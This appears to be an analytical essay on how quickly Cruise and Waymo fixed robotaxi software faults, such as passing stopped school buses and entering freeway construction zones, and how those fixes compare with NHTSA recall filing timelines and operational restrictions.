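A fleet can repeat a mistake on any trip until the company repairs the fault or keeps its cars away from the hazard that triggers it. Cruise updated all its cars two days after one of them hit the bus in San Francisco. Waymo released its final fix for chains and gates almost two years after the first collision that NHTSA cited.

The table shows the number of days from the first known event in each case. "Filed" is the date NHTSA recorded for the company's recall report or, in the bus case, the submission date on Cruise's report.

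| Case | First known event | Fix starts | Fix on every car | Filed | Date on public copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | 23 March 2023 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Towed pickup truck | 11 December 2023 | 9 | 32 | 64 | 67 |
| Utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 8 | Software 13, map 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Chains and gates | 4 December 2022 | 704 | 753 | 890 | 890 |
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 44 | 56 | 77 | 79 |
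| Freeway construction zones (first recall) | 11 April 2026 | 66 | 79 | 62 | 67; amended 82 |

Some public copies of the recall reports carry a later date than the original filing because Waymo amended them. In *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter about the towed-truck recall, NHTSA dated Waymo's report 13 February and asked for an amended version that described the component and explained how Waymo had identified the affected cars. The public copy, dated 16 February, includes both. Waymo probably amended the school bus report too. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a web page based on NHTSA's recall data, gives 8 December as the date of receipt, two days before the date on the public copy. The earlier date fits Waymo's statement on Friday 5 December, reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), that it expected to file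 early the next week.

The starting dates are less certain than the rest. The chain and gate row starts with the earliest collision on NHTSA's list, and Waymo may have known of others. The freeway row starts with a car that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. If the count starts on 18 May instead, when seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area, the fix started on day 29 and reached the last car on day 42.

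Installation time had little to do with fleet size. Waymo took 23 days, over Christmas and New Year, to update 444 cars after the towed-truck collisions. It updated 672 cars in five days after the pole crash, its fastest installation in the table, even though engineers reportedly did the work in person. In June 2026 it updated 3,871 cars in 13 days. The fix for chains and gates took 49 days to reach 1,212 cars, which suggests that Waymo considered it less urgent.

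### Where the 56 days went

For the school bus fault, Waymo took 38 of the 56 days to get as far as deciding to install a fix.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case, which drew no citation, on 22 September 2025, but the company recognised it as such only later. A single event can have many explanations, so people usually see a pattern only after several. NewsNation reported that the Austin district had recorded 12 illegal passes by the time its lawyers wrote to Waymo on 29 October.

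Waymo's engineers found the cause and wrote a software change in October, according to the company's report to NHTSA, which gives no exact dates. A video from a bus shows only that the car drove off, so to find a cause, engineers also need the car's record of what it perceived, what it predicted and which rule made it move.

On 30 October, the day after the Austin letter, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue the change as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule. Waymo did not say whether the letter influenced the decision. The hotfix reached every car 18 days after the decision. Waymo has not published its normal schedule, but as a rough comparison, the August release that caused the problem took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet.

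Six of those days passed before the first installation. Waymo wrote that it installed the hotfix "following successful validation", meaning after tests showed that the change worked and did not make the cars worse at something else. Some of those tests may have happened before the committee met.

Waymo then spent 12 days installing the hotfix in stages. A company that updates a few cars first can watch them for new problems and stop the rollout if it finds any, but the remaining cars keep the old fault for longer. If Waymo updated its cars at an even pace, the average car waited 44 days for the rollout to begin and another six for its turn. Updating every car on 5 November would have cut the fleet's exposure by six days out of 50, or 12 per cent. Spotting the pattern sooner and starting the same rollout two weeks earlier would have cut it by 28 per cent.

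During a staged rollout, cars with the old and the new software share the road, so it is hard to tell which version is responsible for a violation. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version of each car involved in an incident, in enough detail to distinguish updates. It also asked whether and when the company had withdrawn each old version. Waymo has not published its answers, which would show whether any of the five violations that Austin counted between 5 and 14 November involved a car with the hotfix.

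Waymo (2024) wrote that it told the Phoenix police and the state's Department of Public Safety about both towed-truck collisions on the day they happened. It therefore noticed the problem almost immediately, and it spent the nine days before the rollout developing and testing an expedited update. Waymo was already working on updates for chains and gates when NHTSA opened its inquiry, and the final release came almost six months later. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo described that release as the culmination of a series of improvements, so some cars may have become better at avoiding chains well before day 704.

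### How much testing is worth the wait

A rushed fix can introduce a new fault, but a slow rollout doesn't always prevent one. The school bus fault came from an update that Waymo had rolled out slowly.

Suppose the old fault causes f failures a week, and that a company could test its fix for w more weeks before installing it. The wait costs fw failures. In return, the extra testing reduces the probability of releasing a new fault by some amount d. If a new fault would cause g failures a week and take T weeks to find and repair, the testing prevents dgT failures on average. Waiting is worthwhile if

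d > fw / gT

In the school bus case, Waymo linked about 1.7 citations a week to the fault and took eight weeks to repair the whole fleet. If a new fault were as frequent and took as long to repair, f and g would cancel out, and another week of testing would be worthwhile only if it reduced the probability of a new fault by more than 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. Six days of testing had presumably already caught the most obvious problems, so another week might well not have reduced the probability that much.

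An extra week of testing is easier to justify if the new fault could be much worse than the old one. If each week of the new fault did ten times as much harm, the extra week would need to reduce its probability by only 1.25 percentage points. Failing to brake for pedestrians would be far more dangerous than passing a stopped school bus, and the company can't know in advance which kind of fault it might introduce. This is a reason to keep urgent fixes small. Waymo's hotfix also contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behaved around stopped school buses. These may have prevented some violations with other causes, but they also gave Waymo more to test in the same few days.

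The calculation assumes that the cars keep meeting the hazard while engineers test the fix. If the company keeps the cars away from the hazard, f falls to nearly zero and the only cost of more testing is lost business.

### Restrictions are faster than software

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in. Waymo restricted its service the same day. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The restriction applied to all 3,791 cars in the recall, which had the fifth- or sixth-generation system.

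Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, although the company had no permanent remedy yet. NHTSA accepted the restrictions as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

A restriction can take effect quickly because it doesn't change the driving software. Engineers only have to identify where and when the danger is likely, without learning why the car drove into the water or showing that a new version would stop. But a restriction can't target a hazard whose place and time are unpredictable. Weather controls would not keep a car out of water from a burst main on a dry day. Waymo could not have mapped in advance where the tow truck in Phoenix would go, so the only complete restriction for a hazard like the towed pickup would have been to stop the fleet.

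Map changes can be slow too. After the pole crash, Waymo began producing map updates on the day of the accident but did not finish until 4 June, two weeks later, according to its report to NHTSA. By then every car already had the new software. Adding a hard edge around every pole that lacks one requires finding all those poles first, whereas closing a road takes a single map change.

Freeways are easier to restrict because a company can route its cars along other roads. Waymo did this within a day of the Bay Area incidents. According to its report to NHTSA, it began returning cars to freeways four days before the last car received the new software. Presumably only updated cars went back at first.

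### When Waymo could have restricted its cars but did not

Waymo had already restricted freeway driving once that spring, after the six incidents in Phoenix. But The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reported, citing NHTSA's documents, that this restriction applied only to Phoenix. Cars in other cities had the same driving system. A nationwide suspension would have prevented the Bay Area incidents if it had still been in force on 18 May. In April, Waymo had reason to think a local measure was enough, because better information about planned closures could have kept the Phoenix cars out of them, but it could no longer assume this after the Bay Area incidents.

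Waymo's response in the autumn is harder to explain. Its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and the company is not known to have suspended freeway driving in response. Three more incidents followed on 9 November, and Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide only after California's ban, Claims Journal reported. Waymo had already recalled its cars for this behaviour, so even one or two new incidents were a reason to doubt the fix, though eight over five weeks may have looked less alarming than the seven in one day in May.

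For school buses, the best time for a restriction was between 30 October and 17 November, when Waymo knew of the fault but had not yet updated every car. The Austin district later asked Waymo to stay off the road for a little over eight hours a day. Doing so on the 12 weekdays from 31 October to 17 November would have removed roughly 100 hours of service in the city and presumably prevented all five violations that the district counted during the rollout.

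The district did not ask for this until 20 November, three days after the rollout ended, when Waymo could reasonably have hoped the problem was solved. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company had "respectfully declined to stop operating". WSMV described the request as following a violation filmed in December, so the district may have asked again. If so, Waymo's second refusal is much harder to defend, because a car with the hotfix had just passed a bus.

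Waymo's best argument against such restrictions is that some passengers would travel with human drivers instead, who crash more often. At the injury crash rates Waymo publishes, moving 100,000 miles of driving to average human drivers would cause about 0.3 extra injury crashes. This is probably an overestimate, because robotaxis drive some of their miles empty and some passengers would walk, take a bus or wait. The extra crashes have to be weighed against a few illegal passes, each with a small chance of killing a child. Waymo has not published such a comparison, which would require knowing how often an illegal pass ends in a collision.

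A more modest restriction would have been enough for chains and gates. Waymo could have marked a driveway off limits after a collision there, or stopped sending cars through private entrances it knew had gates. Some passengers would then have had to walk to the street. Waymo listed no restriction in its recall report, and it may have decided that low-speed collisions without injuries did not justify one.

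In its December letter, NHTSA asked for documents on the Waymo processes that can lead to "fleet grounding, implementing operational restrictions" or a change in where the cars may drive. For each school bus incident, it also asked whether Waymo had taken the car off the road or restricted other cars, and why. The answers could show whether Waymo has a fixed threshold for restrictions or decides case by case.

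### Why the report often comes after the repair

A manufacturer must file a recall report within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. The crash, the discovery of the cause and the decision to write a fix do not start this period.

At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee can order a software update or restrict the cars as soon as it sees a problem, but the Safety Board decides on a recall, often much later. Its decision came 26 days after Waymo had finished updating its cars in the towed-truck case, 15 days after in the school bus case and 126 days after in the case of chains and gates. Waymo usually files its report soon after the board decides. It did so within three to five working days in the pole, towed-truck, school bus, freeway and flooding cases.

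The exception is the recall over chains and gates. The board decided on the recall on Thursday 1 May 2025, and NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) dates the report 12 May, seven working days later. By those dates, the report was two working days past the five-working-day deadline. NHTSA's letter does not mention a missed deadline, and Waymo may have counted from a later date than the board's decision.

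It makes sense for a company to fix its cars before filing a report if the fix is ready. Cruise updated its cars four days before it decided to file, and delaying the update would not have made anyone safer. Companies also don't have to wait for a fix before they file. In both the flooding case and the first freeway recall, Waymo filed before any of its cars had a permanent fix.

In the school bus case, the Field Safety Committee ordered the hotfix on 30 October and began analysing how the fault's risk compared with that of human drivers. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, 33 days later and eight days after Topka had asked whether Waymo would file one. If Waymo had made that decision on 30 October, its report would have been due by 6 November, and the Austin district could have read an official description of the fault before demanding that the cars stay away. Instead, the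 district had only a letter from Waymo about "certain software updates" and a growing collection of videos.

A late report matters less to a robotaxi company's customers than to private car owners, who may not know about a defect until the recall notice arrives. But the delay leaves bus drivers, road workers, police and others who share the road with robotaxis without knowing what to look out for.

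### Compared with an ordinary recall

In five of the six cases in the table, every affected car already had the fix by the time the company filed its report. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer usually still has most of the work to do when it files. It has to find the owners, write to them, supply dealers with parts or software, and wait for owners to make appointments, which some never do.

NHTSA's schedule for progress reports gives an idea of how long a recall fix can take to reach every vehicle. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, an NHTSA letter dated 17 June 2026, sets out the standard requirement of eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, so the agency expects to follow a recall for about five years. The first report is due 30 days after the end of the quarter in which the manufacturer notifies purchasers. Cruise or Waymo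 finished installing the fix in less than 30 days in every case in the table except chains and gates.

The comparison makes robotaxi companies look slightly better than it should, because it leaves out the time before the repair begins. Robotaxi companies and carmakers both have to notice a pattern and find its cause, and being able to update a whole fleet in two weeks doesn't shorten those stages. Some carmakers can also send software to privately owned cars over the air. But Waymo owns its cars, so it can update them without anyone's consent and take all of them off a freeway in a day, which no carmaker could ask of its customers.

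Because Waymo has no purchasers to notify, it is unclear whether the requirement for quarterly reports ever takes effect. The reports would add little, because they track how many vehicles have received the remedy, and all of Waymo's soon have it. Likewise, the table's column for completed fixes gives the day the last car received the update, not the day the behaviour stopped. Austin's cameras recorded further violations after day 56 of the school bus case, and Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again about three months after day 79 of the freeway case. NHTSA is now reviewing whether the school bus update adequately addressed the defect, a year after Waymo finished installing it (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).
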